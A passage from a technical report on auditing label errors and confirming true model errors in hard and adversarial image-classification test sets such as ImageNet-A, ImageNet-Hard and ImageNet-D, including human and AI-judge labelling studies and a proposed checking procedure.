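| ImageNet-Hard: one model fails on all 324 crops | 3.3% | 11.1% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A: one model, choosing among 200 classes, fails on ten crops | 2.3% | 6.5% | 24.1% |

The ImageNet-D rule fits the curve almost exactly. For screens that add more classifiers, Guo's fitted values are $a = 0.389$ and $\beta = 0.581$, so the prediction is

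$$0.111 \times e^{0.389} \times 0.108^{-0.419} \approx 42\%$$

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that models could recognise many images in earlier hard test sets once somebody had zoomed in on the right place. To exclude images that a model misclassifies only because the object is small or surrounded by clutter, it tests CLIP on 324 differently zoomed crops of each image and keeps the image only if CLIP gets every crop wrong.

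Zooming excludes many correctly labelled images, but it also fails to detect some wrong labels. Guo looked at the photographs that CLIP misclassified without zooming. At least one crop produced ImageNet's label for 91% of the correctly labelled photographs and 75% of the wrongly labelled ones. Guo suggests that a crop can produce a wrong label when it frames a similar-looking object. Zooming still failed to produce ImageNet's label nearly three times as often for wrongly labelled photographs (25% against 9%).

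The ImageNet-A rule departs furthest from the curve, with 24% wrong labels where the curve predicted 60%. ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's classes, and its filter was limited to those. When Guo replayed the rule with all 1,000 classes allowed, the share of images that survived tripled to 6.9%, but the share of survivors with wrong labels rose only to 28%, close to the curve's prediction for this version. The 200-class limit prevents many confusions with the other 800 classes, apparently about equally often for right and wrong labels, so the filter looks stricter than it is.

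Choosing among 200 classes still left unusual photographs. In the correctly labelled ones, the labelled object typically covered 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all photographs of those classes.

### Generated candidates and ImageNet-D

None of these percentages measures the released test set, whose builders started with different candidate images and checked by hand the images that remained after filtering. This matters most for ImageNet-D, because its candidates were not photographs.

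Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) made the images in *ImageNet-D* with Stable Diffusion. They combined each object class with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", and took the object named in the prompt as the label. CLIP gave the intended label for about 94% of the generated images. Zhang and colleagues kept only the images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong.

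Like any search for misclassified images, this screen also tends to keep the generator's failures. Their share of the images it keeps depends heavily on how common they were among the candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that the screen keeps 40% of the failed generations and 3% of the good ones. Failures will then make up 21% of the kept images if they were 2% of the candidates, but only 6% if they were 0.5%.

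Zhang and colleagues therefore had people check the remaining images. Graduate students checked them first, then 679 qualified workers on Mechanical Turk completed 1,540 labelling tasks. They selected images in which they could recognise the main object or it could serve the same function as the labelled class. Some tasks included control images to catch careless workers. The final set has 4,835 images in 113 classes, and Zhang and colleagues report an agreement of 91.09%.

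If that is the share of labels that workers upheld, up to about 430 images may be doubtful. These could explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. ResNet-101 labelled 67.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly but only 12.6% of ImageNet-D images, and the accuracy of another version of CLIP fell from 68.0% to 21.9%.

However, the question was lenient, since an object that could be used as a ladle passed as a ladle. As the procedure is described, the workers also judged only the intended class. In three examples, CLIP called a plunger a tennis racket, a spatula a measuring cup, and a ladle a mixing bowl. If people would also have accepted "mixing bowl" for the ladle image, it has two defensible labels and CLIP's answer is not a true error.

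The scores for multimodal models should be compared with 50%, the score expected from guessing, because Zhang and colleagues had those models choose between the intended class and the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely. LLaVA scored 49.7%. On images of objects in unusual materials it scored 36.3%, so it chose CLIP's answer nearly two times out of three. The two models may share a weakness, or CLIP's answer may sometimes fit the picture.

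Guo's audit of released test sets covered ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard but not ImageNet-D. The 41.4% from the replay comes from applying the four-model rule to ImageNet photographs, so it is not ImageNet-D's error rate.

### What people removed from ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A shows that a test set can be selected for model errors without being full of wrong labels. It started with web photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. Human annotators then selected the clear pictures of single objects, which left 7,500 photographs.

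Guo's volunteer did not find a measurably higher rate of wrong labels in the released set than in ImageNet, although the unclear images could hide a difference. Among the images the volunteer could decide on, 10% had wrong labels (interval 5–16%), which is close to ImageNet's overall rate. ImageNet's rate for the same 200 classes is a fairer comparison, and at 6.5% it also falls within the interval.

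The human selection probably removed many wrongly labelled images, but no one relabelled the original candidates or the full set that passed the screen. We therefore can't tell how much the screen raised the share of wrong labels or how much the selection lowered it.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels without asking people to relabel the set. They took 3,541 ImageNet-A images on which two dissimilar models gave the same answer, and found that the answer contradicted the label 14.8% of the time. On ImageNet photographs from the same classes, such shared answers were wrong only 2.57% of the time. They attribute the difference to bad labels:

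$$(0.148 - 0.0257) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

These 433 labels make up 5.8% of ImageNet-A. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out images on which the two models disagreed. But the estimate assumes that the models share mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. If difficult pictures lead both models to the same wrong answer more often, some of the 433 labels counted as wrong are correct.

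Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, looked at every image in ImageNet-A because they suspected that the backgrounds were causing much of the difficulty. Ten volunteers drew boxes around the labelled objects and removed 127 images that contained several classes or that they could not recognise even when they knew the label. One image labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and one labelled "pretzel" showed some other food.

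127 images is 1.7% of the set, far below Guo's 10%. But the volunteers were looking for an object they had been told was there, which probably made them more willing to accept a doubtful label.

Cropping the photographs to the boxes raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.2%. Part of the gain came from enlarging the object. When Li and colleagues cropped the images but kept the objects at roughly their original size, accuracy was 16.9%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the surroundings, which included other objects that might have been reasonable answers.

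They then built ImageNet-A-Plus, a smaller set of 3,286 cropped images. They left out very small objects and any image that ResNet-50 could now recognise, so in effect they selected for model failure a second time. They also restored enough background for each object to fill about as much of the picture as it usually does in ImageNet.

To test whether people could recognise these images, Li and colleagues trained four adults on 600 ImageNet photographs. Two of them failed to reach 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs and took no further part. The other two labelled 600 images from ImageNet-A-Plus and could look back at the training photographs as they worked.

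| Who gave the official label | Images |
|---|---|
| Both people | 384 |
| One of the two | 169 |
| Neither | 47 |

One person gave the official label for 79.5% of the images and the other for 76.7%. The best classifier in the study scored 49.6% on all of ImageNet-A-Plus. Since at least one person gave the official label for 92% of the images, many of the classifier's mistakes must have been true errors.

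The 47 images that neither person got right are harder to interpret because they could have wrong labels, show something unclear, or require knowledge that the two people lacked. They make up 7.8% of the sample, which is compatible with Guo's range of 5–16% for wrong labels in ImageNet-A. Classifiers also did worst on these images.

Models have improved a great deal since 2021. The best of 103 classifiers that Guo tested scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 images from the full ImageNet-A, using the official labels. If 10% of those labels are wrong, a classifier that always named what was in the picture would score only about 90%. The small differences between today's best scores could therefore depend largely on how often each classifier's answers match the wrong labels.

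### Discarded photographs in ImageNet-Hard

ImageNet-Hard's labels are worse. Its builders collected images from seven existing datasets, applied the 324-crop rule and, as Guo reports, removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. They estimated that 14.7% of the remaining 10,980 images still had label problems.

Guo matched 5,646 of these images to photographs in ImageNet's validation set, so their ReImageNet labels could be looked up. Of the 5,464 with a decided annotation, 32% had no correct label among the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts. Combining this figure with the volunteer's labels for other sources gives 36% for the whole test set.

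Many of the bad images had already failed a human check. ReaL's raters accepted none of the proposed labels for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% of ImageNet's validation set, and Beyer and colleagues discarded such photographs. ImageNet-Hard accepts both ReaL's and ImageNet's labels, so a photograph with no ReaL label keeps its original ImageNet label and could re-enter as a "hard" image.

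Correcting the labels changes the best score less than one might expect from these figures. Guo first added ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers and kept the original labels, which raised the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half from 62.5% to 70.5%. But this scoring still gives a model credit for repeating a wrong label. Under the stricter rule described earlier, which accepts only classes that annotators found in the image, the gain was only one point. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% now counted as correct, but 13% of those previously marked correct now counted as wrong because they named classes that were not in the image.

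Some images with correct, unambiguous labels are also hard for classifiers. Guo took the 5,735 validation photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and found 444 that showed only the labelled class according to both relabellings. A separate group of 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 photographs, 44% on those 444, and 79% on the full validation set.

### Stable rankings and unstable robustness

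The ranking of the models changes little when Guo corrects ImageNet-Hard's labels. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how similar two rankings are by comparing every pair of models. It is 1 if every pair stays in the same order and 0 if half of the pairs swap. For all 103 models on all of ImageNet-Hard, $\tau$ was 0.90, so only about 5% of the pairs swapped. Models in the top ten moved by at most one place. On the ImageNet half with the stricter scoring, $\tau$ was 0.93 and the top ten models moved by up to two places.

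The ranking was less stable on the 444 clean photographs, where models moved by up to eight places from their ranking on all 5,735 images. Some of that movement is probably chance, because 444 images are too few to separate similar models.

Corrected labels can also change what a test seems to show about robustness. A model with high accuracy on ImageNet usually does well on related test sets too, so researchers use effective robustness to ask whether it does better than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. Guo first fitted a line to 67 classifiers trained on ImageNet:

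$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat{a}_H) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(a_I), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $a_I$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $\hat{a}_H$ is its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-Hard. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which usually makes the relationship closer to a straight line. If $a_H$ is the accuracy that the model actually achieves on ImageNet-Hard, its effective robustness is

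$$a_H - \hat{a}_H$$

A model that scores 33% when the line predicts 30% has an effective robustness of +3 points.

Guo calculated this for 22 image-text models, which, like CLIP, can classify images without training on ImageNet's labels. ReImageNet's human annotators supplied the corrected answers for the ImageNet half, and two AI judges, whose accuracy was uneven, supplied those for the other sources.

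| Images scored | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet-Hard | −3.7 points | +2.1 points |
| ImageNet half, corrected by people | −12.5 points | −8.4 points |
| Other sources, corrected by AI judges | +6.5 points | +14.7 points |

Over the whole set, image-text models appear less robust than their ImageNet accuracy predicts with the original labels, but more robust with the corrected ones. Neither half changes sign on its own, however. The correction raises both, and the overall average crosses zero because of the share of images from each source. By a rough calculation, the corrected average would have stayed at or below zero if at least 64% of the images had come from ImageNet, instead of 54%.

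The human correction is more trustworthy than the AI one. An image-text model helped propose the classes that the AI judges could choose from, which might have favoured similar models. When Guo removed the three models that proposed those classes, the result was almost the same, a change from −3.9 to +1.9 points. Direct bias towards those three is therefore unlikely, but the AI correction could still favour labels that image-text models in general tend to give.

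The original negative score is also easy to explain, because CLIP was the filter for ImageNet-Hard, so the set consists of images that one version of CLIP got wrong. That version came last of the 103 models, and related models are likely to share some of its mistakes. Guo suggests, but has not tested, that the wrong labels in the set may also lower the scores of image-text models the most, since the filter kept images whose labels differed from CLIP's predictions.

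Correcting the labels affects effective robustness more than accuracy, because effective robustness is the difference between a model's score and the score predicted by the line, and the correction changes both. When Guo ranked models by effective robustness under the original and corrected labels, $\tau$ between the two rankings was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the model pairs changed order.

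## Who decides what an image shows, and how to check an error

A count of true errors depends on who judged the images. Crowd workers cost little and have no stake in the result, but some are careless and most can't tell similar terriers apart. Trained annotators, such as the seven who relabelled ImageNet for Volkov and colleagues, know the classes better but need preparation. Researchers know the classes too, but if they label images that fooled their own classifier, as members of Bartoldson's team did, they have a reason to judge those images invalid. AI models cost the least but may make the same mistakes as the classifier they are checking.

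The question asked about an image matters as much as who answers it. In several studies of adversarial images, people judge whether an image looks altered, which is a different question from what it shows.

### Do people notice the alteration?

People who design unrestricted attacks often claim that viewers will not notice the changes. In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) say that the changes made by their attack, AdvPP, are difficult for people to detect. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested that claim for AdvPP and five other attacks, using 34,600 ratings from 346 people.

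Each attack started with the same 2,966 photographs from the ImageNet validation set and tried to alter each one until a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes misclassified it. Three attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation model, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each region colours taken from a collection of real photographs. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models to produce a new version of the photograph.

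Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they understood the task. Each then rated 50 originals and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images were attention checks.

An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between two groups, and failing to find one doesn't prove that they are the same. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. If $\Delta$ is the mean rating of the originals minus that of the altered images, the attack counts as imperceptible only if the data rule out both

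$$\Delta < -0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta > 0.2$$

at the 5% level. None of the six attacks passed:

| Attack | Photographs that fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, originals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
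| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove a difference. But for all six attacks the p-value for ruling out $\Delta > 0.2$ was 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would have given very strong evidence that people rated the originals higher. The 0.2 margin is somewhat arbitrary, since it comes from how much the average rating of originals varied between simulated groups of 50 participants. That doesn't affect the result here, because even AdvPP's gap is more than five times as large.

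A seventh attack, designed to fool classifiers without access to them, also failed, with a gap of 1.01. It fooled the ResNet-50 on only 108 photographs.

However, the participants were looking for alterations. The study's advertised title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the instructions showed examples of edited pictures, and half of the images in the main task were altered. People who see an altered image without warning would presumably be less likely to notice the change.

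The ratings of the original images also depended on the attack. People who saw AdvPP's images gave the originals an average of only 0.59, probably because the subtle alterations made them suspicious of every image. Because the originals' ratings vary, SemAdv looks more convincing than ACA when only the altered images are compared, but ACA has the smaller gap between original and altered images.

Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for the participants' judgments. A combined score from eight such measures ranked NCF as the best attack, although people found its images the easiest to spot. Among 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, the best one rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's judgments.

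### Noticing a change and losing the class

In one of SCOOTER's examples, NCF turns a green lizard an unrealistic red. Anyone can see the edit, but it may still be obvious that the picture shows a lizard. A classifier that labels it a teapot has made a true error.

| | People still see the original class | People no longer see it |
|---|---|---|
| They notice the alteration | A red lizard: a wrong answer is a true error | A red smear: there may be no class to get wrong |
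| They do not notice it | A natural-looking lizard: a wrong answer is a true error | A natural-looking newt: "newt" is the right answer |

Fazlija and colleagues asked people only about the alteration, so we can't tell from the ratings how many of the 6,924 adversarial images were valid. They also tested four other classifiers, which labelled about 99% of the originals correctly. The same classifiers labelled between 66% and 92% of the NCF images correctly, which suggests that most of those images probably kept their class, although they were the ones people spotted most easily.

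The five classifiers got only 27% to 36% of the ACA images right. Fazlija and colleagues describe these as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. Many may therefore no longer show the labelled object, even though people rated them more realistic than NCF's images. But the classifiers may also share a weakness that ACA exploits, and only having people label the images could settle which explanation is right.

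AdvPP's design shows how an image can look natural and still change class. It draws images from a product of two probability distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{target}}) \; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

The distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ gives high probability to images that the attacked classifier assigns to the target class, and $p_{\text{dis}}$ gives high probability to images close to the original. If the classifier is robust, the images it assigns to a class tend to look like that class, so the product of the two distributions can be high for images that mix the original with the target class. When Zhang, Zhang and Wischik used pixel distance for $p_{\text{dis}}$ and pushed handwritten digits towards "one", the resulting images showed traces of both the original digit and a one. AdvPP replaces pixel distance with a generative model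 trained on variations of the original, to reduce such mixtures.

Researchers can also ask annotators directly whether the object has been preserved. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) had five annotators vote on whether two images showed the "same item". It told them to accept added or missing accessories but to reject a badly distorted object. This comes closer to checking the class, but it is stricter than necessary, because two different golden retrievers are not the same item even though the label "golden retriever" is right for both.

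### AI models as judges

A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215 ($293). Fazlija and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which can rate all 2,966 images for about $4.90. It rated 96% of the originals as real and between 89% and 95% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack as modified. But it rated only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's as modified.

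GPT-4o gave the originals an average rating of +1.81 and AdvPP's images an average of +0.50. This gap of 1.31 is slightly larger than the gap in people's ratings, so GPT-4o also distinguished the two groups. A researcher who looked only at its ratings of AdvPP's images would have missed this and concluded that those images usually pass as real.

GPT-4 was less accurate than people at identifying what attacked CIFAR-10 photographs show. Guo used two much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels in ordinary photographs and hard test sets. Each model saw an image, its official label and up to four alternatives suggested by classifiers, with a dictionary definition for each label. It could answer that the label was correct, the label was wrong, the image showed no ImageNet class, or the image was unclear. Guo counted a label as wrong only if both models answered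 "wrong" or "no class".

Guo checked the judges' verdicts against ReImageNet, the 2026 relabelling by trained annotators. Precision is the share of flagged labels that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the judges flagged. The table also gives scores for ReaL, the 2020 relabelling, on the same photographs.

| Photographs | AI judges: precision | AI judges: recall | ReaL: precision | ReaL: recall |
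|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Selected by a failure screen | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The AI judges raised fewer false alarms than ReaL but missed more of the wrong labels, partly because both models had to agree. On one group of screened photographs, each judge alone had a precision of 0.79, and their recalls were 0.73 and 0.75. Requiring agreement raised precision to 0.83 and lowered recall to 0.66.

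The judges' flags had higher precision on screened photographs because half of those photographs had wrong labels, so most flags were right. This doesn't mean that the judges were more careful with them. By a rough calculation, they wrongly flagged about 11% of the correct labels there, compared with 3% on random photographs.

On ImageNet-A, the judges did much worse. One volunteer had called 14 labels wrong, and the two judges together flagged only one of them. With a recall of 0.68, they should have found nine or ten. Some of the 14 may be the volunteer's mistakes, although the volunteer raised no false alarms on the control images. Cases the judges left undecided also counted as correct labels. At least one judge objected to 15.8% of the labels in a larger ImageNet-A sample, but both objected to only 4.0%, so requiring both judges to agree may have hidden some errors. Whatever the reason,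 researchers can't assume that a judge will be as accurate on one test set as on another.

### When judge and classifier share a blind spot

The main danger in using an AI judge is that it may share the classifier's weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 adversarial images fool a classifier, but people can still see the original class in all of them. A judge that misreads a random 5% of the images would wrongly dismiss 50 of the classifier's errors as not being errors. But if the attack also fools the judge 40% of the time, the judge would dismiss 400, and the researcher would conclude that the classifier is much more robust than it is.

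*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) used a committee of three AI judges to answer yes-or-no questions about images. Each judge answered without seeing the stored label, the tested model's answer or the other judges' answers, and could also answer "uncertain". In an audit of 100 apparent failures, 45 were true errors by the model and 37 were wrong labels.

The committee removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels. Of the 35 cases it kept, 30 were true model errors, a precision of 85.7%. But it discarded the other 15 true errors, 12 of them because it disagreed with the stored labels. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when the judges disagreed with correct labels, they were probably often repeating the model's mistakes. The committee was also calibrated on these 100 cases, so it might do worse on new ones.

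Adding more AI judges may not help much. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine judges of text carried about as much independent information as two. By a standard formula, $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two if $\rho$ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.3. The figure for judges of images could be different, but they too may have learned from similar data.

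People also share mistakes, for instance about look-alike species, but an attack designed to fool a neural network is less likely to fool people in the same way. A sample of human labels is therefore the best check on an AI judge. The labelled images should be of the same kind as those the AI judges and come from the same attack.

### Confirming an error before release

In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) had people check a test set before publishing it. The set is for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The researchers ran a leading detector, EfficientDet-D7, on photographs from OpenImages, a large public collection. In 43,860 of them, the detector made at least one apparent mistake with more than 80% confidence.

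Many of these were probably labelling mistakes, because OpenImages does not label every object. If a photograph shows a horse and a pig but only the horse is labelled, a detector that finds the pig is marked wrong.

Five annotators therefore checked each photograph to see whether the object in the box belonged to the class in the dataset or to the one the detector had predicted. They also judged whether the object could be "obviously classified", which meant that the box had to fit it and that it could not be blurry, partly hidden or just a picture of the real thing. The annotators had to pass quizzes before they started and maintain a good score afterwards.

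After a majority vote, 7,934 photographs remained, or 18.1%. The 82% of apparent errors that were rejected included some real ones, since the annotators also rejected photographs in which the detector was clearly wrong about a half-hidden object. Lau and colleagues give only the total, so the share of rejections due to wrong labels is unknown.

On the remaining photographs, the detector's average precision, a summary score out of 100, was 13.6, compared with 53.4 on its usual test. Some of the objects belonged to none of the 80 classes the detector could assign. For example, it labelled a shark as an aeroplane, but it had no "shark" label. Ignoring such objects raised the score to 26.6, about half the usual figure. The detector therefore did badly even on clear objects for which it had the right label.

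### A procedure for checking errors

The studies above suggest seven steps for checking the errors in a robustness test. Most have a precedent, but none of the studies used all seven, and combining them is this report's inference from the results.

1. Confirm the starting image. Before the attack, people should check that the image shows the intended class and no other listed class. Otherwise an old labelling mistake can look like a new error, or the attack may only move the classifier from one correct label to another. Dunn and colleagues had judges do this, and Fazlija and colleagues used ReaL's labels. The cost is a second round of labelling and a smaller test. ReaL left 39,394 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and Fazlija and colleagues then had to replace or crop photographs in many classes because of watermarks, filters and other edits.

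2. Hide the classifier's answer. Labellers who know it may look for reasons to accept it. Guo's volunteer saw no model's answer, and neither did the AI committee in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*. The evidence that this matters is mostly indirect. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* reports that a short quotation of another judge's supposed verdict can mislead AI judges. But when Guo removed the alternatives that classifiers had suggested, the share of labels that the AI judges called wrong fell only from 38% to 35%. The step costs little, since the researcher only has to mix the predicted class with other plausible ones.

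3. Offer "unclear" and "nothing meaningful" as separate answers. An unclear image may still show its intended class, while a meaningless one does not. Dunn and colleagues offered both answers. The cost is less certainty, because people use these buttons often when they have them. Guo's volunteer marked 28% of all items unclear.

4. Ask about both the intended class and the predicted class. A classifier's answer may be right even if the intended label is right too. Lau and colleagues had annotators check both. This roughly doubles the number of questions, and labellers will need definitions and example photographs for unfamiliar classes.

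5. Include unattacked controls. They show whether labellers are careless, unusually strict or unfamiliar with the classes. Half of the images in SCOOTER's main task were originals, which doubled the number of ratings needed. Guo spent much less, mixing 30 controls and 20 repeated items into a set of 450, but could then estimate the volunteer's error rate only roughly.

6. Label successes as well as failures. Removing bad images only from the failures makes a classifier look better than it is. Tramèr and colleagues had people label altered digits regardless of what the classifiers answered. Extending this to attacked ImageNet photographs is an inference, since the studies described here labelled only the failures or asked a different question. A random sample of the successes would keep the cost down.

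7. Report a range, from the confirmed errors alone to the total with the unclear images added, as Guo did for wrong labels in ImageNet-A. The cost is that overlapping ranges leave the order of two classifiers undecided.

The researcher should also fix the voting rule before seeing any answers, and shuffle successes, failures and controls together.

This is affordable for a moderately sized test. SCOOTER's £215 paid for about 5,000 usable ratings, or 4.3p each. If five people judged each of 500 failures, 500 successes and 200 controls, the 6,000 judgements would cost about £260 at that price, and checking the 1,000 starting images would add £215. The real cost would be higher, because naming an animal takes longer than the seven seconds or so that SCOOTER's participants took to rate whether a picture looked real.

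To cut the cost of labelling a large test, people could label a random sample of the images and an AI judge could label the rest. Comparing the judge's labels with people's labels on the sample would show how often the judge is wrong on that attack's images, both when the classifier is right and when it is wrong.

### One image from start to verdict

SCOOTER's green lizard can serve as an example. The photograph and the red recolouring are real, but the classifier's prediction and the votes below are invented. Suppose the classifier predicts "eft" after the attack. This is ImageNet's class for a young newt living on land, which is often bright red or orange.

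Five people first look at the original photograph. All of them see a green lizard and no other listed object, so the image stays in the test.

Five other people then see the red version, but not the original or the classifier's answer. Their list contains "green lizard", "eft" and several other reptiles and amphibians, each with a definition and example photographs. They can also choose "something else", "unclear" or "nothing meaningful". Their instructions are to ignore unnatural colours, because someone who took "green" literally might reject that label for a red lizard.

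| Does the image show this class? | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lizard | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Eft | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The same five people also label 20 unaltered photographs of lizards and newts, and each gets at least 18 right. They can evidently tell lizards from newts, so their votes on the red image are probably not guesses.

The perceived class is therefore "green lizard", which matches the intended label, and most of the labellers rejected "eft". The image is a valid adversarial image and the classifier's answer is a true error. The researcher adds this answer to the confirmed errors, even if all five labellers noticed the red paint.

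If three of the five had been unable to choose between a lizard and an eft, the image would have been unclear and would count as an error only at the upper end of the range. If most had accepted "eft" and rejected "green lizard", the classifier would have been right.

The classifier might also have kept its original answer, "green lizard". The image would then count as a success, and if it came up in the random sample, labellers would answer the same questions about it. If most of them saw an eft, the image would be recounted as an error.
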